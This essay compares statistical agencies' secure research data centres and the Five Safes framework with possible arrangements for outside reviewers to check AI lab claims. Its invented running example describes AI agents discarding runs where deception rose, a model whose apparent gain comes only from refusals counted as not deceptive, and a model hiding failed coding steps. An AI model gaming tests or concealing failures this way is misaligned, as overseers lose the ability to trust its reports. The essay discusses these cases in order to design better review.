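# Secure research data centres and the Five Safes framework as models for reviewing AI lab research

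## How secure research data centres work, and why AI labs might copy them

A research data centre is a secure facility or computer system where approved outsiders analyse confidential data without taking it away. In the UK it is also called a trusted research environment. Statistical agencies run these centres because researchers want to study survey answers and tax records that the agencies have promised to keep secret. Many agencies decide the terms of access using a framework called the Five Safes, which splits the decision into safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs.

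AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, face a similar problem. They publish claims about how their models behave, and outsiders cannot test many of those claims without material that the labs keep private. Publishing the material would give it to competitors and to anyone with bad intentions, but if nobody outside the lab sees it, the public has to take the lab's word. Statistical agencies have let some outsiders use confidential data without publishing it for more than twenty years, and their written rules for doing so are an obvious starting point for AI labs.

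### From application to published table

These agencies mostly guard microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than totals and averages. The person or firm that a record describes is the data subject, and the body that holds the records and manages access to them is the custodian. Removing names from records does not always hide who they describe. A firm with 30,000 staff and large exports of engineering services, for instance, may be recognisable from those details alone. In *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, Ritchie and Green therefore call records that have only lost their names and addresses "de-identified", because someone with unrestricted use of them could still identify the data subjects. They reserve "anonymised" for records that carry no reasonable risk of identification even in unrestricted use.

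For example, researchers studying British firms after the 2016 Brexit referendum used the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, to link firm-level data on services trade, foreign affiliates and business characteristics. According to ONS, they found that firms shifted from exporting services directly to supplying them through affiliates inside the EU, and that this shift was associated with lower employment and sales at home. Nobody could have found this in published totals, which do not show whether the firms that exported less were the same ones that supplied more through affiliates.

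To repeat the study today, each researcher on a team would first apply for accreditation, which under UK law lets trained and approved people use confidential data. The team would also apply for accreditation of the project, setting out its aims, methods and the datasets it needs. ONS staff check that the application is complete and the research feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, and the owners of the datasets decide whether to consent. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, accredits the project. In the year to September 2026, projects took an average of 56 working days to go from submission to approval, including about 21 that ONS spent waiting for or working with the researchers. It took another 33 working days on average for the data to be ready. The median for this stage was 17, because a few very slow cases pulled up the average.

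ONS then opens a project space on its own system and adds the datasets named in the application. Many of its business datasets include a reference number for each firm, which ONS replaces with a code that means nothing outside the system. When the same code appears in several datasets, the team can match a firm's trade to its employment without learning the firm's name. The researchers log in from an approved place, which may be a bookable terminal at an ONS office or, for less sensitive datasets, their own organisation's premises. They can study the records but cannot remove anything from the system.

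Suppose the analysis yields a table showing how many firms in each industry opened EU affiliates after 2016, and the team asks ONS to release it. ONS officers check every such request, according to *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* from ADR UK, a research programme that helps fund the service. They check whether the table fits the project's aims and whether it reveals anything about a single data subject, as a cell with only one firm in it might. If the table passes, the team can publish it in a paper, while the underlying records stay in the secure service.

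The American system is similar but judges a project's purpose differently. The US Census Bureau lets outsiders use its confidential records only if the project also benefits the Bureau's own data programmes. *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers advises researchers to allow at least six weeks for the release of a typical set of results. Researchers must also document the steps from the first dataset to the final estimate in enough detail for Bureau staff or other researchers to reproduce the work. An outside reviewer of an AI lab would want the same kind of record, but the lab would have to supply it.

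*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes the arrangement as two flows of information. Detailed data go to a small set of people, and later the outputs go to the general public. The custodian decides separately what may pass in each flow, so a researcher can see a great deal but publish only a little of it.

### The Five Safes

At the beginning of 2003, the board of ONS received a proposal for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a scheme for managing confidentiality that had four dimensions: projects, people, settings and outputs (Green and Ritchie, 2023, *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*). The scheme described one facility, so the level of detail in the data hardly varied. ONS added "safe data" when it wanted the scheme to cover everything it released,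 including files that anyone can download. Green and Ritchie date the addition to 2008 or earlier, and Ritchie dates it to 2007 in *The 'Five Safes'*.

Statistics New Zealand suggested the name "Five Safes" around 2012. American versions often still have four safes, because an early US adopter, the NORC/NIST Data Enclave, began using the scheme in 2005, before the fifth was added. The statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway now use the framework to describe their research data centres, and the French centre applied it to arrangements it already had. South Australia wrote the five safes into a data-sharing law in 2016. The framework's spread owes much to the convenience of a shared vocabulary, and Green and Ritchie warn that using it does not guarantee good practice.

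The table gives Green and Ritchie's question for each safe, slightly reworded, and the strength of control they suggest for three ways of releasing the same dataset.

| Safe | Question | Open data on the internet | Download under licence | Research data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | None | Some | High |
| People | How far can the custodian trust the users? | None | Some | High |
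| Settings | How well does the environment protect the data? | None | Some | High |
| Outputs | Could the results breach confidentiality? | None | None | High |
| Data | Is the level of detail right? | Very high | High | Minimal |

The table's columns matter more than its rows because the five controls are meant to be judged together. A custodian that puts a file on the internet cannot control who uses it or why, so the file itself has to provide all the protection, and the custodian blurs or removes detail until nobody can identify anyone in it. In a research data centre the other four controls are strong, so the custodian can remove names and other direct identifiers and leave the records otherwise almost unchanged. Both arrangements may be acceptable. The word "safe" is meant as what Ritchie calls "a scale, not a switch", but some organisations took it to mean that every dimension must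 be safe on its own.

Designers consider the questions one at a time and then together. Someone planning the computer system may assume at first that training can make users competent, and someone judging a project's purpose may assume that a suitable room exists. They then have to check that these assumptions are compatible, for example that the training is enough for the system the engineers built. Ritchie suggests choosing the data's level of detail last, once the custodian knows who needs the data, for what and where. Green and Ritchie acknowledge that the detail is sometimes fixed in advance and the other controls must adjust to it. AI labs are likely to face this situation often, because they can't reduce the detail in a trained model the way a statistician can by rounding salaries.

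The Five Safes framework has no rule for which projects to approve or how much risk is too much, so two custodians could both apply it carefully and reach opposite decisions.

### The two institutions

The ONS Secure Research Service grew directly out of the 2003 proposal. It opened in January 2004 as the Virtual Microdata Laboratory and took its present name in 2017. South and Corti's *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)* describes the original laboratory as a set of standalone computers run by a team of four, which researchers used by travelling to a secure room. In July 2026, ONS counted 868 current projects and 254 project starts over the previous 12 months, and the service offered 149 datasets. About 55% of users are academics, a quarter are government analysts, and the rest are from companies and charities.

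ONS once planned to close the Secure Research Service and move its users to a newer platform, the Integrated Data Service. According to ONS's *An important update about the transition from the SRS to the IDS*, the older service would have stopped taking new projects at the end of September 2024 and run down by March 2026. The programme's board withdrew those dates after a review of whether the new platform could meet users' needs. In July 2025 ONS announced that it would keep the older service running indefinitely and that the replacement had stopped accepting outside research applications, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025). The replacement's website had closed by October. This history suggests that setting up a comparable facility for AI labs could take longer than a few months.

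In the United States, the Census Bureau and research institutions jointly operate 37 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. According to the Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, researchers use them to access confidential data from censuses and surveys, records that link employers to employees, and administrative files from federal and state agencies. Researchers work on the Bureau's servers from terminals without hard drives, and the Bureau's own files are not physically in the centres. Researchers hold an appointment called Special Sworn Status, which binds them to the same secrecy law as the Bureau's employees. The handbook does not organise its rules under the Five Safes, but the controls correspond closely. Bailie and Gong use the centres as an example of a physical data enclave, with very high control over the setting and low control over the detail of the data.

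The closest public measure of American demand for the centres is the number of applications to a portal that also handles other applications. All 16 federal statistical agencies and units share the portal, which received 317 applications in 2025, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, the federal agency that manages it. There would probably have been more if four agencies had not paused reviews, postponed their application window or withdrawn datasets during the year. Agencies took an average of 53 days to review an application for one agency's data and 129 days when several agencies had to agree.

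### What an AI lab would have to show

An AI lab's research leaves behind model weights, code, training data and logs, but the public often sees only the final written claim. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The code trains and tests models, and the logs record each run's settings, progress and failures. When AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing code and launching experiments) do the work, they also leave transcripts of the steps they took.

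AI labs and statistical agencies have different reasons for secrecy. The Census Bureau protects the people who gave it their information and have no part in the research. A lab mostly protects its own property, including its knowledge of how to build more capable models. Some of its secrecy also protects the public, since a thief could misuse the weights of a dangerous model. Training data and transcripts may contain personal information too, and the agencies' methods for protecting it should need little change.

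ONS permits machine learning inside the Secure Research Service only where the products are static, such as tables, reports or code, and it forbids researchers to bring model files in or take them out. The ban on taking models out would suit an AI lab very well, but the ban on bringing them in would be inconvenient, because reviewers with thousands of logs to read would probably want an AI model of their own to help.

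*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that as AI systems grow more capable and widespread, relying only on what companies choose to disclose for assurance will become less and less tolerable. It proposes giving third parties deep, secure access to non-public information so that they can verify the companies' safety and security claims. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators currently often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which weakens their tests and reduces confidence in the results. It adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for a governance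 framework to fill much the same gap.

One trial has tested part of the idea. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, ran an evaluation for the AI lab Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and answers and the code to run the test. OpenMined put all of this into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that can certify which program it ran. The institute never obtained the model, Anthropic never saw the questions, and the certificates proved that only code approved by both sides had run. Once set up, the test took under two hours. Testing the largest models this way would need significant further engineering.

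The trial is good evidence that two parties can run a test together without revealing their secrets to each other, but weaker evidence about reviewing research. Both sides had to agree on the code beforehand, and a reviewer following up an odd result does not know in advance what code the next step will need. A research data centre allows this open-ended work and relies instead on checking what leaves the centre.

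A non-exhaustive search in late 2026 found no published proposal to apply all five safes to the review of an AI lab. Green and Ritchie limit their account to research uses in the public sector. They exclude AI modelling because, they say, operational uses of data present different challenges.

### A running example

An invented example can show how each control would work. A lab reports that AI agents ran 4,000 training experiments and found a method that cuts a model's deceptive answers on a test from 12% to 4%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that would be a drop from 120 deceptive answers to 40. Outside reviewers ask to check the claim.

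The simplest check is to run the test again on both versions of the model. Reviewers would need the test, the rule for counting an answer as deceptive, and a way to question both models, though not necessarily the weights. A second run could confirm the 4%, but it could not show that the new method caused the drop or rule out that the model had merely learnt to recognise the test. To investigate those questions, they would also need the code, the logs and the training method. Quite possibly, nobody at the lab has read more than a fraction of the 4,000 runs. If so, the transcripts may be the best record of why the agents kept some results and discarded others.

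All five of the framework's questions apply to this request, but the custodian is now also the party whose claim is in doubt. Someone has to decide whether the check is a proper use of the lab's secrets, which reviewers to trust, where they will work and whether they see all 4,000 logs or a sample. The question of which outputs to release may be the hardest. If the reviewers find that the improvement vanishes when they reword the questions, they can say so without revealing how the lab trains its models. But if they find that the improvement comes entirely from one unusual training setting, they can't explain their finding without revealing that setting to competitors.

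## Approving projects and vetting people

Under the Five Safes framework, custodians assess the purpose of a project separately from the conduct of the person, and a researcher needs approval on both before opening a file. An honest, well-trained economist might want tax records in order to tell a client what its rivals earn, and the custodian should refuse however trustworthy the economist is. A student with an excellent question about low pay might be careless with the data, for example by leaving a printout on a train.

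Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, argue that the project should come first. They ask people on their data management courses to rank the five safes, and participants have made good cases for all five. Academic writing has traditionally ranked safe data first, because removing detail lowers the risk whatever else goes wrong. Ritchie and Tava tended to rank safe people first, but reconsidered after an Australian consultation on sharing data between government departments. Most of the concerns in the consultation were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and how to stop a department reusing data obtained for another purpose. They conclude that a custodian should settle the purpose before anything else. The controls on people, settings and outputs then put that decision into practice.

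They also object to leaving the whole decision to the data holder. Refusing to share may not harm the holder, but everyone else loses what the research would have shown. An AI lab has an even stronger reason to refuse, because a review takes staff time and may embarrass the company.

### The UK: research for the public good

The main legal route in the UK is the research chapter of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, which allows public authorities to give researchers de-identified information. It protects information about companies as well as people, but does not cover records that health and adult social care bodies hold for those services. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit the researcher, the project and the organisation that prepares the records. In its *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026), the Authority counted more than 6,400 accredited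 researchers, 12 accredited environments and nearly 1,300 accredited projects.

Under the Act, the Authority can accredit a project only if the research is in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) lists six ways to meet this test, and a project's main purpose must be at least one of them. A project can provide evidence for public policy, for public services, or for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the economy or to people's lives. It can extend knowledge of social and economic trends, or improve the quality of existing research. It can also aim to replicate, validate, challenge or review research, including official statistics. So a researcher who suspects that ONS has published a wrong figure has a recognised reason to request the records behind it.

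Applicants must also name everyone who will use the data, ask for no more data than the project needs, and make the results openly available. Accreditation lasts for up to five years.

The Research Accreditation Panel oversees these decisions. According to the terms of reference in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), it has an independent chair, at least six independent senior researchers, at least three representatives of government bodies that supply data, and a senior representative of the National Statistician. It asks five questions about a project:

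- Is there a public benefit?
- Does the analysis have merit?
- Is the project feasible?
- Has the team dealt with the privacy implications?
- Has the project passed a formal ethical review?

For a routine project, staff at the secure environment check the application against a tool that the panel has approved, and the Authority accredits the project. The panel receives periodic reports on these projects, which it can audit. Projects that need independent advice go to panel members, usually by correspondence, who have five working days to respond. Every member assigned must approve the application. The Authority publishes a summary of the applications that the panel rejects, with the reasons. Applicants can appeal only on the ground that the panel broke its own procedures or that something else went materially wrong in the process, not because they disagree with its judgement. The panel's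 chair sits on the group that hears appeals.

ONS requires fully accredited researchers to have either a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics or at least three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants take a free course on data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control (the methods for judging whether a statistic reveals something about a single data subject). They must pass a test and sign a declaration to protect confidentiality. They retake the test after five years. People who lack the required degree or experience can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague agrees to supervise them and accept responsibility for any breach of the declaration.

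Anyone can look up which projects and researchers have been accredited. The project list in the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* gives each project's name, researchers, legal route, protected datasets, secure environment and accreditation date. A second list names the accredited researchers, and the Authority leaves someone off it only for exceptional reasons.

### The US: a benefit to the Census Bureau

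An American applicant starts at the shared federal portal, which Congress called for in a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking. The portal has a catalogue of datasets and a common application form. The agencies that own the data still review requests under their own laws and agreements.

At the U.S. Census Bureau, at least two subject experts review a proposal, and other staff check policy, disclosure risk and whether the data exist. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* gives twelve weeks as the maximum for this stage. The research must have a statistical purpose, which excludes commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. Applicants must show that public data would not be enough and that the project will bring the Bureau at least one of thirteen kinds of benefit. An economist studying new firms might meet the benefit requirement by documenting errors in the Bureau's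 records of when firms started.

The duty to benefit the Bureau lasts as long as the project. Under the handbook of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, the lead researcher reports each year on progress towards the promised benefits. The team must also write at least one technical report describing those benefits in detail. The Bureau holds back the final results until it receives a document describing which benefits the project delivered.

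The US checks people much more heavily than the UK does. Applicants for Special Sworn Status give fingerprints and complete an online background check covering past addresses, foreign travel, education, jobs and references. The Bureau does the first review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency interviews the applicant and does the final one. The Bureau tells researchers to allow at least three to four months. All applicants, including US citizens, must have lived in the US for 36 of the past 60 months and belong to a US-based institution. Approved researchers must keep living there, and the Bureau suspends the status of anyone who works abroad for three months or more. Researchers take a lifelong oath of confidentiality and repeat their security training every year.

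### Staying within the approved topic

Under the February 2026 handbook, researchers with Special Sworn Status may use the Bureau's records only for the approved project and only with the approved datasets, and "casual browsing" of confidential data is illegal. A new line of research needs permission if the proposal did not explicitly cover it, even if it fits the project's general theme. The researcher can request an expansion of scope or submit a new proposal. The Bureau rarely grants expansions and allows no more than two per project. It will not release results outside the approved topic, even if they reveal nothing about any data subject.

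The Bureau's strictness probably comes from the law, which allows it to swear in outsiders to assist with its own work. Research that nobody has linked to a benefit therefore has no clear legal basis.

British researchers also have to stay within their approved projects. ONS requires a team to get approval before changing a project's purpose, and reviews requests for changes like new applications. But *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises data services not to check routinely whether each set of results is in scope. It suggests asking researchers to confirm this themselves, and reviewing past results only if there is evidence of a problem.

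Green and colleagues doubt that routinely checking whether outputs fall within a project's approved scope could achieve much. For example, a team with an approved project on low-paid work might ask to release a table about housing or commuting. The team could argue that both affect which jobs people take, and an output checker would probably struggle to prove otherwise. Green and colleagues would still ask researchers to confirm that their outputs are within scope, because this may make some of them stop and think. They also expect researchers to stray from scope most often where the procedure for changing it is slow and cumbersome, so they would look at that procedure before adding checks.

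In the guide, Green and colleagues also say they know of two cases in which researchers asked to release results outside their project's scope, both on obviously different subjects from the original proposal. That is very few for services that have handled many hundreds of projects, but it can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody systematically looked for other cases and a checker would miss subtler ones.

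The authors also report good evidence that researchers do not falsify results to smuggle data out or hide information in the files they submit. Honest mistakes are more common. Some services used to release intermediate results quickly and require a second clearance before publication. Researchers generally followed this system, but they regularly made the mistake of presenting final results in public without the second clearance. The American handbook lists penalties for repeated offences but gives no figures on how often the Bureau imposes them.

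### Vetting the reviewers of an AI lab

In the running example, outside reviewers want to check a lab's claim that AI agents found a way to cut a model's deceptive answers from 12% to 4%. Most of the controls on people would carry over. Labs hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want, so a background check is reasonable. A course and a test would also make sense, though the course would have to teach reviewers how a published finding can reveal a training method. British law already has a similar role. Researchers may show confidential information to a peer reviewer who is checking their work before publication, provided the reviewer has full accreditation.

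A public register would also be useful. Each entry could name the reviewers, the claim they are checking, the models and records they can use, and the date of approval, without describing the training method. If the register also listed rejected applications with reasons, as the Authority does for its panel, outsiders could see whether a lab kept turning down its critics. The register would not show whether the approved reviewers were financially and socially independent of the lab.

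The American residence rule would be a bad fit for reviewing AI lab research. Under it, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the secure enclave trial with Anthropic, could not review an American lab's research from London. ONS similarly forbids access to its Secure Research Service from outside the UK. Two governments could solve this by recognising each other's vetting, but a lab that copied either rule would exclude many qualified reviewers.

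Lifelong secrecy also needs adjusting. An economist can do little with one firm's payroll remembered from a confidential file ten years earlier, but a reviewer who learns a new training method can use it in their next job without any document passing an output checker. A lab would therefore have good reason to ask where reviewers plan to work next, and perhaps to keep them from joining a competitor for a time. Because training methods go out of date or become public, a secrecy period of a few years may be enough for know-how, while personal information in transcripts should stay confidential for life.

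### Why the benefit test fails

The British public-interest test would work for the purpose of the review. It covers attempts to replicate, validate, challenge or review research, which include checking the claim about deceptive answers, and it does not require the result to help the organisation that holds the records.

The American test does require this. Applied to a lab, it would allow outsiders in only if their work benefited the lab. The lab would judge that benefit in advance, and could easily find more of it in a review of its strongest claim than in one of its weakest, even though its own scientists may well agree that the lab benefits from learning that one of its claims is false. The Bureau's reviewers also consider whether a proposal supports the Bureau's credibility and public trust in it. A lab that adopted this criterion could reject a review for being critical.

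The rule about statistical purposes also doesn't work for reviewing AI labs. The handbook defines a statistical purpose as describing a group in aggregate, and nobody may use data collected for such purposes to make decisions about a specific person or business. This rule protects people who answered a survey and never agreed to an investigation. But a review of a lab's claim has to reach a conclusion about one specific business, and regulators may want to act on that conclusion.

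The Bureau's handbook has one ground for granting Special Sworn Status to researchers and a separate one for people whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau. Researchers have no right to the status, and the Bureau chooses those who can further its own agenda. A reviewer testing a lab's claim has more in common with the auditor. But this arrangement is hard to copy, because an auditor's access rests on a law that requires the audit, while a lab that invites reviewers voluntarily can decide not to.

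### Following an unexpected flaw

A strict scope rule would soon hinder a review. Suppose the approved proposal lists two analyses: rerunning the 1,000-question test on both models, and repeating it with reworded questions. The first confirms that deceptive answers fell from 120 to 40. But a reviewer reading the answers notices that the new model often refuses to answer, and that the scoring rule counts refusals as not deceptive. If 80 of the earlier deceptive answers have become refusals, they account for the whole improvement.

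The proposal did not mention refusals, so under the American rule the team would have to use its first expansion to study them. In doing so, the team reads the training logs and finds that the agents seem to have discarded runs in which deception increased. It uses the second expansion to investigate those runs. Then it finds that the new model conceals failed steps when it writes code. This may be the most important finding, but the team would need a new proposal to pursue it, and a decision could take twelve weeks, by which time the lab might have replaced the model.

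An economist in a research data centre loses less from such a delay, because a census file will still be there next year. Economists also usually know which relationship they want to estimate, while reviewers looking for faults often can't say in advance what they will find. A lab that controlled the list of analyses could also leave out the ones that worried it.

Even so, there are good reasons for some limit. Lab staff have to find records, explain them and answer questions, and running tests on large models costs money. Without a limit, a review of one claim about deception could expand into the lab's product plans. Each extra file reviewers open is also one more that they could leak by accident or that a thief could reach through their accounts.

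A fixed list of analyses also has a scientific advantage. Suppose reviewers run a statistical test on each of the 4,000 experiments, using the common threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. They should expect about 200 false alarms even if nothing is wrong. A reviewer who picked out the worst few could make sound research look bad.

One possible fix is to approve a research question instead of a list of analyses. UK LLC, a British service for data from long-running population studies, takes a similar approach in its guidance *Requesting an amendment*. Researchers must keep their analyses within the scope of the original project, and they submit an amendment if the research question changes or starts to shift. The service then decides whether the change is large enough to need a new application.

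For the lab's claim, the question could be whether the new method makes the model less deceptive and whether the lab reported the evidence fairly. Reviewers could then examine the refusals, the discarded runs and probably the concealed coding failures without further permission. The question would not cover a weakness in the lab's payroll system, but reviewers who came across one could report it to the lab and carry on with their work. If they found something serious outside the question, they could request an amendment and get an answer within days, preferably from someone other than the lab.

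A lab could fairly object that a broad question hardly limits reviewers, since determined ones can connect almost anything to deception, just as a study of low pay can stretch to cover housing. The agreement could meet much of this objection by capping the staff time and computing that reviewers may use, and by putting the most sensitive material, such as the weights, off limits unless the question can't be answered without it. To deal with false alarms, reviewers could record every test they run and publish the number of tests alongside their findings.

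Reviewers may also need to explore the data before they can write a good question. The British registers include exploratory projects, which cannot publish outputs. A lab could similarly let reviewers read a sample of the logs for a week before they settle on a question. The reviewers would have to be free to use anything they noticed in the main review, because otherwise the lab could use the exploratory stage to hide bad news.

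### Criminal law and contracts

A researcher with Special Sworn Status who discloses confidential information faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Bureau has separate penalties for researchers who release results without approval when it would have cleared them. For a first offence, it suspends the researcher's access and normally sends a copy of the warning letter to their supervisor. A second offence brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. Two or more confirmed breaches at one centre within 12 months can lead to the centre's temporary or permanent closure, which gives the host university a reason to monitor its users.

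In the UK, someone who receives personal information for research and discloses it in identifiable form can be imprisoned for up to two years, fined, or both. The general offence applies only if the person knows the disclosure is unlawful or is reckless about whether it is. Its exceptions include legally protected whistleblowing and journalism in the public interest, but the separate rules for information from the tax authorities contain neither. The Authority can also withdraw accreditation, for instance from someone who lied in an application or carelessly let an unaccredited person see identifiable data, though the researcher can appeal.

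An outside evaluator at an AI lab is bound mainly by a contract with the lab, although stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. If the evaluator breaks the contract, the lab can end the evaluator's access and sue. That may deter careless disclosure, but a small non-profit could never pay what a leaked training method is worth. The evidence that researchers rarely steal data comes mostly from academics who face criminal penalties and want to use the same service again. It may not hold for reviewers who mainly face a lawsuit and could sell what they learn for far more money.

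Contracts also leave more power with the organisation under review than the criminal laws do. Under those laws, a public prosecutor decides whether to charge someone with revealing confidential information. A lab that can end a contract at will may do so because it dislikes a finding, and evaluators who know this may soften their reports. The contract could reduce this risk by listing the only grounds for ending access and letting an outsider hear appeals.

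A law that made it a crime for reviewers to leak information would give labs more reason to open their records. But if it copied the British tax rules, a reviewer who found a serious danger could be prosecuted for warning the public. The general British offence would be a better starting point because it protects whistleblowers.

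## The controlled room and computer system

Penalties for leaking information apply only after a leak, but a safe setting makes leaking harder because the custodian controls what can enter the room and the computer system, what can run there and what can leave.

### Inside an American research data centre

Researchers enter the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers with a badge from the Census Bureau. Under the centres' handbook, they must badge in every time, even when they walk in behind a colleague. Except in an emergency, they may not open the door to anyone else, including cleaners, security guards and researchers who forgot their badges. The centres ban laptops, tablets and USB drives. Researchers may bring a phone but can't use it for calls, messages or the internet, although they can listen to music they downloaded beforehand.

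Inside, the researcher uses a terminal without a hard drive to log in to the Bureau's central servers, which do all the calculations. Each team has its own project space there, and someone on two projects gets two separate spaces. The network has no connection to e-mail or the internet. Researchers have a small selection of statistical software, including Stata, SAS and R. With passwords and system logs, the Bureau can hold each person accountable for what they do on the system.

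Researchers cannot physically add files themselves. A team that wants to compare firms' records with exchange rates, for instance, sends the exchange rates and a form to the centre's administrator, and Bureau staff upload the data. If the team did not list the extra data in its proposal, it must first explain why the project needs them. Code written elsewhere also goes in through the administrator.

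The Bureau e-mails results to the team once it has cleared them, and never releases them on paper. Printers in the centre watermark every page with a notice that the law prohibits disclosure, and researchers log when they print and when they shred any page that contains tax records. Handwritten notes must stay in the centre, so a researcher who wants to take one out must type it up and submit it for review.

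The rules also cover conversation and e-mail. Two members of the same team may not discuss an uncleared result outside a secure Bureau facility, even to say whether an effect was positive or negative. They may not e-mail such a result from memory, even to a Bureau employee. Even revealing that a particular firm appears in the data counts as a disclosure. No equipment can enforce these rules, so the Bureau relies on training, the oath of confidentiality and the threat of prison. It also allows some projects to use remote access, where it has even less control over who hears what.

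### Three levels of access in the UK

ONS matches the place of work to the sensitivity of the data. The owner of each dataset sets its access conditions. At level 1, researchers must use a dedicated secure room, such as a safe room at an ONS office or a SafePod. At level 2, they can also work in their own organisation's office if ONS has approved its security. At level 3, they can also work from home, at a registered address, if the organisation has approval for that too. A project has to follow the strictest conditions among its datasets, so a team using any level 1 data must work in a secure room, whatever approvals their employer has.

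ONS is stricter about phones than the Census Bureau and allows them only for receiving login codes. It also monitors the service continuously.

A SafePod is a small prefabricated room, usually in a university library. ADR UK's *SafePod Network completes installation programme across the UK* says that many researchers can now reach one within an hour. According to the SafePod Network's *About A Safepod*, each pod measures about 2.7 by 3.3 metres and has a camera, a controlled door and space for up to two people. A local coordinator checks the researcher's identity, and only coordinators can open the compartment that holds the computer equipment. According to *SPN Security Services*, the network also offers a wearable tag that switches the screen off when the researcher steps away.

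One pod can serve several custodians. All the pods follow the same design and procedures, so a custodian that accredits one has in effect accredited the rest. AI labs could share a network of rooms in the same way. Reviewers would not have to travel to each lab's headquarters, and no single lab would own the room they worked in.

### Secure rooms for AI reviewers

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure rooms for AI audits in a post on the Alignment Forum. They start from two leaks. Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024 a model from the French lab Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company that had received a copy. Mistral's partners were developing products, not auditing the model, but Meta and Mistral both lost control of their models once they had handed over the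 weights.

Volkov and colleagues expect labs to react by limiting outsiders to sending questions to a model, which they consider too little for a good audit. They instead propose secure rooms like those where governments let people read classified documents. Auditors would leave their phones and other belongings at the door and have full access to the model inside, and staff would regularly search the room for hidden devices. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop, without USB ports or a printer connection, that can only connect to the lab's research system. The lab could lock the laptop remotely if it detected unusual activity.

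The post treats the effect of a secure room on an auditor's productivity as unknown and leaves it to later work. The room might reduce productivity by 20%, or by a factor of two or ten. A factor of ten would stretch a six-week review to more than a year.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a "clean room" that comes close to the American research data centre. Reviewers work on a virtual desktop that can connect only to approved models. The lab disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the reviewers do. Reviewers have to visit a secure room at the lab's headquarters to see the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights.

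A framework from RUSI, published in May 2026 with support from Google, gives a fuller account of the risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from AI labs. The table lists the seven risks it identifies and some of the controls it recommends.

| Risk | What could happen | Some recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports, session logs |
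| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns, non-compete clauses |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its safety controls | None listed separately |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the model's safeguards | Retraining only in an isolated copy, time limits on access |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals confidential material | Security training, a duty to report incidents |
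| Credential compromise | An attacker steals a reviewer's login | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the review ends | Automatic expiry, a checklist for closing accounts |

The framework also rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, although a lab could limit the damage by giving reviewers a copy and deleting it afterwards. For capability reconstruction, RUSI rates the risk from information about training as high and the risk from reading the weights as only medium. It calls all the ratings indicative. Many of the incidents behind them did not involve outside evaluators, so they show that such harms are possible but give little idea of how often evaluators cause them.

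### Setting up the room for the running example

For the check on deceptive answers, the lab could put copies of both models, the test, the code and all 4,000 experiment logs on an isolated system, which the reviewers would use through terminals.

The isolation would protect the lab from weak security at the reviewers' organisation. If the experiment logs never leave the lab's servers, an attacker who breaks into the reviewers' network can't find them there. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

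Logging the reviewers' activity would also help if the training method leaked, because the log would show who had opened the relevant files and could clear the others. But it would also show the lab what the reviewers suspected. ONS has no reason to care which wage records an economist looks at first, whereas a lab that saw reviewers opening its discarded runs could start preparing a defence. An outside body could hold the log and show it to the lab only if there were signs of a leak.

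Transfers by staff need a similar change. Reviewers might write 1,000 reworded questions to find out whether the new model has merely learnt to recognise the test. If lab staff upload the questions, they can read them first and adjust the model. To prevent this, the lab could record a digital fingerprint of each model's weights before the questions arrive, and the reviewers could check that the models they test still match. Someone independent could also upload the questions. The transfers would have to be fast, because reviewers may rewrite their tests several times a day. The Census Bureau, by comparison, tells researchers to allow at least a week for the release of a typical set of programs.

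### Computing power, live models and AI assistants

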